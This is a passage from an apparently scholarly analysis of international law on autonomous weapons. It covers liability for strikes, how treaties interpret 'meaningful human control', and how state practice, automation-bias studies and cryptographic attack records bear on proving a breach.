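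But even after a commander has been put on notice, a later mistake is a crime only if the commander launched the munition with the mental state that the crime requires. Lawyers disagree about what that mental state is.

### The person who launches it

Gaeta argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon performs the physical act of the crime, which is directing or launching an attack. This is so even if the software chose the target or malfunctioned. A prosecutor therefore doesn't need to treat the munition as an agent or the commander as its superior. The difficulty is proving the commander's state of mind.

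Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" if the attack causes death or serious injury. According to the ICRC's commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness, roughly meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Gaeta reads the ICTY as having accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and the ICC's appeal judges have held that foreseeing a result meets this standard only if the person regards it as virtually certain. The table applies both approaches to the radar mission.

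| What the commander knew before launch | ICTY approach | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| The munition would almost certainly hit the technicians' radar | Crime | Crime |
| Weather radars can match the profile, and nobody had checked the area for six hours | Probably a crime | Probably not a crime |
| Nothing about weather radars | Doubtful | Not a crime |

The bottom row is doubtful under the ICTY's approach. The trial judgement that Gaeta cites requires only that the attacker "should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status, which sounds more like negligence than recklessness.

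The difference between the two standards could matter a great deal in a long campaign. Suppose one launch in twenty hits a civilian transmitter. An officer who launches one munition takes a 5 per cent risk, which may be reckless but is far from virtual certainty. If the officer launches a hundred and the risks are independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian transmitter is over 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the officer was virtually certain to hit civilians, and the defence would answer that each launch was a separate attack with a small risk. Article 36 feared that counting a whole campaign as one attack would weaken the targeting rules, but here it would help the prosecution.

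Programmers are even harder to convict. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and Gaeta notes that programmers usually do their work in peacetime, with no particular war in mind. Another lawyer, Marta Bo, thinks programmers could still be liable if they could foresee the risk of a crime, because they partly determine how the weapon will behave when it is used.

### How serious is the accountability gap?

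Lawyers call the difficulty of convicting anyone in these cases an accountability gap. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, thinks other lawyers have exaggerated it. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) explains in a reply that Heller compares mistakes involving autonomous weapons with those people make, and expects the weapons to be more accurate.

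The comparison is fair but incomplete. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter often commits no war crime either, and lawyers do not usually treat that as a reason for armies to stop using soldiers. But different soldiers tend to make different mistakes. Gaeta cites Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology and warns that a flaw in one autonomous system is likely to exist in every identical system. The error that killed the technicians could recur wherever the armed force uses the same munition, even if the weapon is more accurate than soldiers on average.

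The gap is also narrower than it sounds, because the state remains responsible for unlawful strikes by its own forces, though there may be no person whom a court can convict.

Some people want to close this gap by extending command responsibility to cases in which no human subordinate committed a crime. Spadaro objects that this would punish people for negligence merely because they were supposed to be in control. Spadaro would rather ensure that someone has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible for what it does; that person's superiors could then be liable in the ordinary way.

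A treaty could help with this even if it created no new crime. If it required commanders to know what a munition might mistake for a target, a commander who complied would have to learn about weather radars. Launching anyway without a fresh check would then look much more like recklessness than ignorance, though recklessness might still not be enough for a conviction at the ICC.

### Does a test for institutions fail on the battlefield?

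Zamani sees a use for meaningful human control as a framework for institutions, but doubts in the Lieber Institute article that it would work in actual combat. Zamani gives the example of Russia's Uran-9, a ground robot whose remote control frequently malfunctioned in Syria.

Zamani's comparison with the attribution tests is strongest for overall control and complete dependence. Judges applied those tests by studying budgets, appointments and years of correspondence, which an officer with ten minutes to approve a launch could not do. The comparison is weaker for effective control, because the ICJ rejected general arguments about the contras and the Bosnian Serbs and asked who had directed the particular operation. Command responsibility likewise depends on both a superior's general powers and what that superior did about particular crimes.

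A purely structural standard would also have missed the main failure in the weather-radar example. The munition had passed its tests, and a careful review might have approved it for use away from civilian transmitters. The technicians died because the staff relied that day on a check that was six hours old. Lawyers could have set a maximum age for such information in the rules of engagement, so the crew would not have had to interpret "meaningful" themselves. Zamani is right that crews need something more definite than the phrase, but the standard should still cover their decisions, translated into specific rules like this one.

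### The trouble with calling an operator a commander

Kgomosotho has a different worry, that borrowing legal terms loosely can change what the law seems to require. IHL obliges commanders to make sure their subordinates know the law, and software cannot understand a legal duty. The operator of an autonomous weapon is therefore not its "commander" in the legal sense. Kgomosotho would rely instead on the direct criminal responsibility of the operator, the programmer or whoever decided to use the system.

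This is good advice for anyone drafting a criminal statute or a military manual. Calling the operator a commander would invite a court to look for a crime by a subordinate, which cannot exist, when the operator may have carried out an unlawful attack. But the warning is about labels, and is not a reason to ignore how judges have examined control. Kgomosotho praises the scrutiny that governments gave to "meaningful human control" as a model for examining other new terms.

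### What treaty drafters could borrow

*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. This use is more promising than prosecuting people for a machine's "crimes". The most useful part of the doctrine is the test of material ability, under which it did not matter that Mucić had no letter of appointment. Likewise, an abort button would count as control only if the operator could actually use it to stop an attack.

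Material ability has limits that also suit weapons. Finland told the expert group that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. The wording that the United States suggested for autonomous weapons, like Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, covers only feasible measures. It provides for measures "to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement". Drafters would need to prevent a government from buying a munition without a radio link and then claiming that cancellation was not feasible, which they could do by requiring feasibility to be judged from the choice of weapon onwards.

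The list of indicators in *Bemba* is also a good model, although the indicators themselves would have to change. Judges could ask whether the weapon had responded to abort commands in realistic tests and whether operators had ever rejected one of its targets. As in *Bemba*, no single indicator should be decisive. A supervisor who approved the last thousand targets may have had excellent software or may have stopped paying attention.

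Drafters could adopt the ICJ's focus on the specific operation. A ministry could not then answer a complaint about a particular launch by citing its policy on responsible use, just as proof that the United States had financed the contras did not show who controlled a particular attack.

A treaty should not let people supervise weapons as loosely as the law lets commanders supervise soldiers. A commander can send a patrol out for two hours without watching it, partly because the soldiers have legal duties of their own and can hold their fire if they see technicians beside a weather radar. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* says that the radar-hunting Harpy can search for 2.5 hours, compared with about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation for HARM, a homing missile used against similar targets. Circumstances can change during the Harpy's search, which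 can last more than thirty times as long as HARM's flight, and nobody is on board to notice.

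## How would the term gain meaning after a treaty is adopted?

Undefined treaty terms often gain a fairly definite meaning within a few decades. Governments declare how they understand the terms, armed forces include them in their manuals, and courts occasionally apply them. "Meaningful human control" could gain meaning in the same way, but only if other governments can see enough of this practice.

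### How lawyers interpret a treaty

Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how to interpret a treaty's terms. These rules are also customary law, so they bind states that are not parties to the convention, such as the United States and Türkiye.

Suppose a treaty requires "meaningful human control over each attack", and a tribunal must decide whether the radar mission complied. The staff had checked for civilian transmitters six hours before launch, and the munition killed two weather technicians.

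Under Article 31, the tribunal would start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The ordinary meaning excludes someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, but it doesn't settle whether a six-hour-old check is good enough. The context includes the rest of the text, including the preamble, so if the next article required users to be able to deactivate a weapon, the government could hardly argue that choosing a target profile is always sufficient. If the treaty's purpose was to protect civilians, the tribunal would be reluctant to excuse a staff that skipped an easy second check.

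The tribunal must also look beyond the text and take account of three things: later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them, which would include the duties of distinction and precautions. A government might also invoke the ICJ's effective control test because it too uses the word "control". That argument should fail, because courts use the test to decide whether an act is attributable to a state, and Article 31 gives a term a special meaning only if the parties intended one.

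Article 32 allows the tribunal to look at the negotiating records and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. It can use them to confirm its reading, or to choose one if Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. The records from Geneva would be of limited help, since on control after launch they mostly show that Pakistan, Norway, Singapore and Israel disagreed.

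### Which conduct counts, and when silence does

Later practice is therefore the most likely source of a more precise meaning. The International Law Commission adopted thirteen conclusions on the subject in 2018, and the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) reproduces them in full.

Any conduct by a party in applying the treaty can count as practice, whether by its government, legislature or courts. A military manual, a statute or a decision to approve a weapon could each qualify. The conduct of companies and charities does not count, although it may help in assessing what states do. For example, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons,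 and how the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions". If a control treaty had bound the United States, the Pentagon's conduct, unlike Anthropic's, might have been evidence of how the country interpreted the treaty.

Practice can settle the term's meaning under Article 31 only if it shows a common understanding that the parties "are aware of and accept". The parties must have taken a position on what the treaty means, so a temporary working arrangement doesn't count. Practice carries more weight if it is clear and specific, and may carry more if it is repeated. Practice followed by only some parties can still count under Article 32, but only as a supplementary aid to interpretation.

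A party's silence may count as acceptance of how others read a treaty when the circumstances call for a reaction. Suppose a treaty has 60 parties, of which 12 own radar-hunting munitions. At a meeting of the parties, ten of the owners announce that they read the treaty as requiring a check for civilian transmitters within an hour of launch, and they invite comments. If nobody objects over several years, a tribunal could reasonably find that all 60 accept the one-hour limit. If the other two owners object, there is no agreement, and the limit remains the view of ten states. If the ten had instead put their reading only in classified manuals, the other parties' silence would not show acceptance, because they would not have known about the limit.

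The way states apply a treaty can narrow or widen the meaning of a term, but lawyers presume that the parties intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend it. A state that carried out attacks with no human involvement would struggle to present this as an interpretation of "human control".

### "Feasible" precautions

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions" to spare civilians but doesn't define "feasible". When the United Kingdom signed the protocol in 1977, it declared that the word meant "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances, "including those relevant to the success of military operations". The ICRC's commentary later called this last criterion too broad, since a government could use the success of an operation to justify neglecting its humanitarian duties.

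In 1980 the negotiators of the CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons kept the first half of the British definition but changed the second to refer to "all circumstances ruling at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations". Belgium, Italy, Canada, Germany and others declared much the same understanding when they joined Additional Protocol I, and the United Kingdom switched to it when it ratified in 1998. The amended mines protocol of 1996 added examples of what to consider, including the effects on local civilians for as long as the minefield exists, fencing and warning signs, and whether alternatives are available.

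Governments reached the definition mostly through declarations and negotiation, and few now dispute it, though a purist could object that a definition in one treaty doesn't bind the parties to another. The definition also helps to decide cases. For example, telephoning the national weather service before the launch would have been practically possible, so the commander could not avoid the duty merely by saying that the call was inconvenient. The definition is much less helpful for deciding how many hours old a check may be.

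### "Excessive" civilian harm

A court did more to clarify proportionality. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo between 1992 and 1994. At his trial in 2003, the ICTY had to explain how to judge whether an attacker should have expected "excessive" civilian casualties. It asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available.

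One of the incidents was the shelling of a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja in June 1993. About 200 people were there, including many children and a significant number of soldiers. The judges said an attack on such a crowd would clearly be excessive even with the soldiers present.

The test sets the viewpoint a court must adopt, but not how many deaths are too many. The viewpoint is also open to some dispute. In 2000, a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia suggested using that of a "reasonable military commander", who might value a military advantage more highly than a well-informed civilian would. Under either version, a commander cannot escape liability by sincerely believing that the harm was acceptable.

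A similar test would work fairly well for autonomous weapons. A reasonably well-informed user of the radar munition would know that some weather radars match its target profile. The test would be harder to use to convict people, because the Rome Statute makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the expected harm was "clearly" excessive.

### Whaling "for purposes of scientific research"

The third example comes from outside the laws of war. The whaling convention of 1946 lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". After the International Whaling Commission stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, Japan kept whaling in the Antarctic under such permits. Australia sued, and the ICJ decided *Whaling in the Antarctic* in 2014.

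The Court declined to define scientific research. To decide whether a programme was *for purposes of* research, it asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It called this an objective test and held that the answer could not depend simply on what the government believed.

Japan had planned to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each season. In the first seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, but it did not revise its objectives. The Court also found little sign that Japan had considered whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing, and thought the scientific results were limited for a programme that had killed about 3,600 minke whales. It held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, although it accepted that the programme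 broadly involved science.

This is the best precedent for "meaningful human control", because the treaty seemed to leave the matter to each government and the Court still reviewed the decision. A tribunal could examine the radar mission similarly. If the search limits were meant to keep the munition away from civilian transmitters, the tribunal could ask whether 20 kilometres, two hours and a six-hour-old check were reasonable means of doing so, and whether the staff had considered a smaller area or a later check. A government could then no longer argue, as the one that burned the bus does, that whatever limits it chose must have been meaningful control.

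The judgment also shows that practice does not settle a treaty's meaning when the parties are divided. Australia relied on Whaling Commission resolutions that favoured non-lethal methods. The Court refused to treat them as an agreed interpretation because many had passed without the support of all the parties, including Japan. But it said that Japan should give them due regard as part of its duty to cooperate with the Commission.

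Japan had to submit its proposed permits to the commission's scientific committee, so the judges had plans and sample sizes to examine. Armed forces publish nothing comparable about their missions. Japan was also free to withdraw from such scrutiny. In 2015 it excluded disputes about living marine resources from its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2019 it left the whaling convention.

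### Who could interpret a weapons treaty?

The CCW has no court and no clause sending disputes to the ICJ. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented. Bosnia could sue Serbia because the Genocide Convention contains such a clause, and Australia could sue Japan because both had made general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have no such declaration in force. Germany and India do, but Germany excludes disputes over deployments of its forces abroad, and India excludes those connected with armed conflict. Unless the new treaty had its own clause, the Court would be unlikely to rule in cases against the states that make or use most of these weapons.

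The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without any state's consent. The opinion would not be binding, though governments would find it hard to ignore. The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons shows the risk of asking about every possible circumstance at once. A narrower question, such as whether a user must be able to learn about changes after launch, would give the judges something more definite to answer. The CCW's parties could not ask it themselves, because only UN organs and authorised agencies may request an opinion. Even the World Health Organization's request failed in 1996, because the Court held that the legality of using nuclear weapons was outside the organization's work.

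National courts sometimes interpret the law of war in detail. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the targeted killing of suspected militants and interpreted "a direct part in hostilities", another term that Additional Protocol I leaves undefined, to decide when a civilian is taking such a part. The court required reliable information about the target before an attack and an independent investigation afterwards. American judges have been less willing to rule on such questions. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim over the 1998 missile strike on a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory because it raised a political question. A national court's judgment counts as the practice of only one state.

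Former enemies can also create a tribunal after a war. In 2004, a claims commission set up by Eritrea and Ethiopia held that Eritrea had failed to take all feasible precautions when its aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in Mekele. But states rarely agree to create such a tribunal, and nobody can count on one when a treaty comes into force.

Meetings of the parties are the most realistic forum for settling the term's meaning. According to the International Law Commission's conclusions, a decision at such a meeting can express an agreed interpretation whatever its form, including when the parties adopt it by consensus. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but its first article doesn't mention using them. At a review conference in 1996, the parties declared that use would effectively violate that article.

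Parties to a control treaty could likewise declare that "meaningful" requires the user to know what a weapon may mistake for a target. Any one of them could block this under the CCW's consensus rule, but a decision adopted by consensus would carry real weight. The parties would also have to make clear that they were interpreting the treaty, because meetings often only offer a range of practical options. A committee of independent experts could work faster, but parties that stayed silent about its views would not be presumed to agree with them.

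### If Türkiye repeated its understandings

Türkiye's statement of September 2026 was about a non-binding report, so it is not practice under any treaty. Türkiye asked for the statement to go on the record and on the convention's website. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair agreed, but recording a statement does not mean accepting it. No other delegation spoke when the chair invited further comments, but a remark about a non-binding text hardly called for a reply. If a treaty followed, the statement would at most be part of the negotiating history under Article 32.

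If Türkiye repeated the statement when it joined the treaty, the effect would depend on whether the statement was meant to interpret the treaty or to change Türkiye's obligations. A declaration that only explains how a state reads a clause is evidence of that state's view. It becomes part of the agreed meaning only if the other parties accept it, and their silence doesn't normally count as acceptance. A statement meant to exclude or change an obligation is a reservation, whatever the state calls it. Other states can object to a reservation, but a state that doesn't object within twelve months normally counts as having accepted it. A state may not make a reservation that the treaty forbids or that defeats the treaty's object and purpose.

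Other states would probably accept Türkiye's understanding that nobody has to exercise constant, direct control. Norway and Ireland share this view, and a treaty might well include it. Türkiye's claim that the term creates no standard beyond existing IHL is more contentious. If the treaty used only the phrase "meaningful human control", that reading would be possible, and other states would have to contest it. If the treaty expressly required a means of deactivating every weapon, a declaration that this duty added nothing to Türkiye's obligations would look much more like a reservation, and states that disagreed would have a year to object.

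### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" as practice

National policies give some idea of what practice might look like. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. The American one is the best known. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires engineers to design autonomous weapons so that their users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

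The directive is fairly precise about procedure. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before armed forces receive them. The radar munition would need both approvals, while a supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles would not. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or stop or ask the operator for further input. If engineers change a weapon's algorithms or intended targets so substantially that it no longer fits its original approval, the officials must review it again. The expert group ran out of time to agree on reviews after such changes.

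The directive is much vaguer about the judgement itself. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for reusing the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that in 2016 the United States described the vagueness as deliberate. The article also finds a gap in the rule that a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Suppose a swarm of drones is sent after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. The expert group's chair used almost the same example to explain its definition, so the same uncertainty could pass into a treaty.

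A cautious policy is also not necessarily an interpretation of the law. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can apparently carry out a whole attack by themselves, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to strike. An armed force may keep such a rule because it doesn't yet trust the software. It could then drop the rule later without contradicting anything it had said about its legal duties.

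American policy may already be changing. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline of 3 September, the day before the expert group adopted its report. The memorandum says that AI systems should be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct what they do. But its overall aim is to speed up the adoption of AI, and it provides for a classified annex. A week after the memorandum, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement.

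The Senate Armed Services Committee took a stricter approach on 10 June. According to Liang, its draft of the annual defence bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but requires weapons to have features including human supervision, a means of intervening or ending an attack, and records of how the system selected its targets. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law. Although a committee draft is not state practice under any treaty, an enacted statute could be, and it would carry more weight than a general phrase in a directive because it would be public and specific.

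This would count as practice only if the United States joined the treaty. If it did not join, the directive might still influence allies that buy American weapons or fight beside American forces, and those allies' conduct would count if they were parties. The term might therefore gain a stricter meaning under a treaty without the major military powers, since the states most likely to object would have no part in interpreting it, but the treaty would also bind fewer of the states that own the weapons.

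### What weapon reviews could add

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers could define "meaningful" more precisely because they have time and test data. At present, however, they assess weapons against existing law. The organisation Article 36 argued in its 2017 paper that states should adopt a duty of human control, together with guidance on how reviewers should assess it.

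It suggests practical questions. Which military objects fit the target profile, and which other objects might? Can a commander understand the area where the weapon will strike, and could circumstances change during the search? What does the weapon report back, and can anyone change its instructions? The answers affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter running time. A reviewer who asked which other objects might fit the profile would have had a good chance of discovering the problem with weather radars before any crew received the munition.

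The organisation would also require another review when an armed force connects existing equipment in a new way, for instance by letting separate software direct an armed drone that people used to control. Sari points out in his EJIL: Talk! article that the expert group's definition depends on what a combination of components can do, so a sensor that might feed data to an autonomous weapon could also need a legal review. Governments may not have intended this, and how they handled such sensors would be an early sign of how broadly they read the treaty.

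The main weakness of reviews as practice is secrecy. Article 36 of the protocol doesn't oblige states to publish their findings, and armed forces have good reasons not to tell an enemy what might confuse a weapon. Türkiye's September statement likewise rejected any reading of the report that would require states to share source code or training data. Even identical reviews would not show a common understanding if they were never published. Governments could publish the legal tests they apply without disclosing how a particular weapon performed. That would be enough for other governments to accept or reject those tests.

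### Whether practice would raise or lower the standard

In the optimistic forecast, "meaningful" would gain meaning much as "feasible" did. Governments would declare their understandings on joining, find at annual meetings that they mostly agreed, and write the shared parts into manuals. After an accident involving a weather radar, several might announce that they would now require a fresh check before launch. Others would copy them, partly because their lawyers would want a number to put in the rules of engagement. A meeting could then adopt the practice by consensus, adding a time limit to a duty that the treaty had described only as "meaningful" control.

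Practice could also weaken the standard. Radio jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to use weapons that need no link to an operator. Just Security describes a Russian munition, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets without any contact with a person. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous. In June 2025 Ukraine struck Russian airfields with drones whose operators selected the targets, but the drones could continue by themselves if they lost the signal. If such weapons became normal, governments that planned to buy them would have little reason to object to those of other states. Most of the other parties might then come to accept State Z's view that proper programming is enough control.

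If Z secretly used its munitions without adequate checks, it would breach the treaty without changing its meaning, because the other parties could not have accepted a practice they didn't know about. But if Z published a manual saying that programming was sufficient, repeated this at every meeting and met no objection, it could eventually argue that the other parties had agreed. Under the presumption against amendment, Z could not use this argument to remove people altogether, but it could still reduce their role to choosing a target signature, an area and an hour.

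The weaker outcome seems more likely in the first years of a treaty, unless its parties agree to publish their policies. Armed forces are secretive by habit, no court is likely to have jurisdiction, and under a consensus rule the least willing party controls what a meeting can adopt. Preventing a permissive reading from becoming the agreed one is much easier than establishing a strict one, because a few clear objections are enough to show that the parties disagree. Governments that want a strict reading would have to keep objecting, including to an ally's manual.

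## How could a breach be proved?

Even if the parties to a treaty agreed on what "meaningful human control" required, someone would still have to show that a particular attack lacked it. Suppose engineers add a radio link and an approval setting to the radar munition. When the setting is on, the munition circles over a transmitter until a person approves the dive, instead of diving by itself. The wreckage would look the same whether the setting was on or off.

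Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warned that making a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Older arms control treaties mostly dealt with things that inspectors could count or measure. Unlike a missile silo, a software setting can't be photographed by satellite. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent yet.

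### What an approval proves

Suppose the government produces a log showing that an operator pressed "approve" four seconds before the dive. The log is good evidence that the setting was on and that somebody was there. It does not show what the operator knew, or whether the operator had time to think and could have refused. Article 36 imagines a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and that person would also leave a complete log of approvals.

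| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Did a person approve the attack? | The command log, and a code or key that identifies the operator |
| Did that person have enough information? | What the screen showed, the age of the intelligence, training records |
| Was there enough time? | The interval between alert and approval, the number of targets per shift |
| Could the person have refused? | Earlier refusals, tests of the abort command, orders about how many targets to approve |

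Outsiders can sometimes estimate the time spent on each target without seeing a log. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) imagines a traditional process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Two officers working eight-hour shifts would have 16 hours between them, or at most about 19 minutes per target on average. At 500 targets a day, they would have less than two minutes per target.

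A small staff does not prove careless approval, because software may have done the work that people used to do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the American targeting system Maven let 20 people perform about as well as an Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff. But an investigator would want to know which checks those 20 people still made themselves.

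### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used to find suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, quoting six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

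The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. In a statement the Guardian published, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would be lawful. Kahn and her co-authors also think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post article, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

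A twenty-second review could be the last step after analysts had spent hours on a file, or the only human check. The competing accounts may also overlap. If commanders had decided in advance that a certain confidence level was enough, the final officer would have had little to examine. War on the Rocks (2026) describes how a machine-generated list can narrow the choices until approval becomes "a procedural act". To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know when officers opened each file and what was in it, and the Israeli military holds those records.

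A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover this dispute. A tool that only recommends targets, and leaves people to approve and carry out the strikes, probably falls outside the CCW expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon, though IHL still governs every strike. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that these tools have escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that they preserve human judgement. But if an armed force connected such a tool to a drone that could attack without approval, the combination might meet the definition even if officers kept the approval step switched on.

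### Do people defer to machines?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject its advice when it deserves trust. The experiments don't show automation bias to be so strong and universal that a court could presume that an operator who approved a machine's suggestion had not really judged it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with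 the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include sensible changes of mind as well as mistakes.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, as estimated by the paper's statistical model.

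The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. This figure is harder to trust because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people whose first answer already matched the AI's correct advice, so they had no reason to change it.

The largest military experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but calls this a single study with clear limitations. The study compared trust in two sources, so participants could have been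 more wary of the system and still have examined its targets poorly. They also weren't working through a long list of targets during a war.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants, 135 in one experiment and 423 in another, saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemies or civilians, and had to remember how one of them was marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. The researchers made the task uncertain on purpose and say it does not resemble military procedure, but an operator who sees the words "match found" and cannot check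 them is in a similar position.

People may defer to other people as readily as to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 49 per cent of those with a robot and 48 per cent of those with a human changed their answers. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that fatigued participants looking for undersea threats were more confident in their false alarms. An operator's honest testimony that they were sure may therefore be weak evidence if they made the decision at the end of a night shift.

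A complainant would therefore need evidence about the particular crew. An armed force could produce some by planting false targets in exercises and recording how many the crew rejected. A crew that rejected 45 of 50 false targets would be credible even if it had approved its last thousand real ones. Such tests would be especially useful for accurate weapons, because earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate.

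### Records that are hard to alter

Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They proposed checking each attack afterwards instead. For a remotely operated weapon, the scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander.
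2. A program computes a *hash* of this record, a short code that would come out differently if anyone later changed even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command. The station also sends them to a second box on the weapon, which logs the time of firing.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes, while the armed force keeps the records.
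5. If somebody questions an attack, the state hands over the record and the inspectors compute the hash again. A match means that the record is unaltered.

According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), Richard Garwin proposed similar cryptographic commitments in 1990 for declaring NATO and Soviet forces in Europe.

Armed forces would object that the records reveal their tactics and the quality of their sensors. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, answers that inspectors would at first hold only hashes of the records and would request the records themselves months later, when they no longer affected the fighting. The delay would protect tactics better than sensors, since an enemy could still exploit a sensor's weakness a year later. Altmann accepts that nobody knows whether states would release the records.

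The scheme assumes that an operator approves each attack, but the original radar munition has no operator after launch. The staff could still hash their planning file at launch, including the target profile, the search area and the latest check for civilian transmitters. This would stop them from replacing a six-hour-old check with a one-hour-old one after the technicians had died.

A matching hash doesn't show that the original record was true. Staff who entered a false time before the launch would still get a valid hash, and a video of someone's hands cannot show whether that person was thinking. A state could also leave the boxes off weapons it never declared. Altmann says researchers still need to systematically study the ways of cheating.

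### Inspections and investigations

Inspectors could examine the software, but Altmann expects armed forces to find this much too intrusive, and a state could upload a different version once the inspectors left. Türkiye has already rejected any duty to share source code. Inspectors could more practically check the glass boxes, observe exercises and look for outward signs of autonomy. Altmann mentions reactions that seem too fast for a person, and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could direct.

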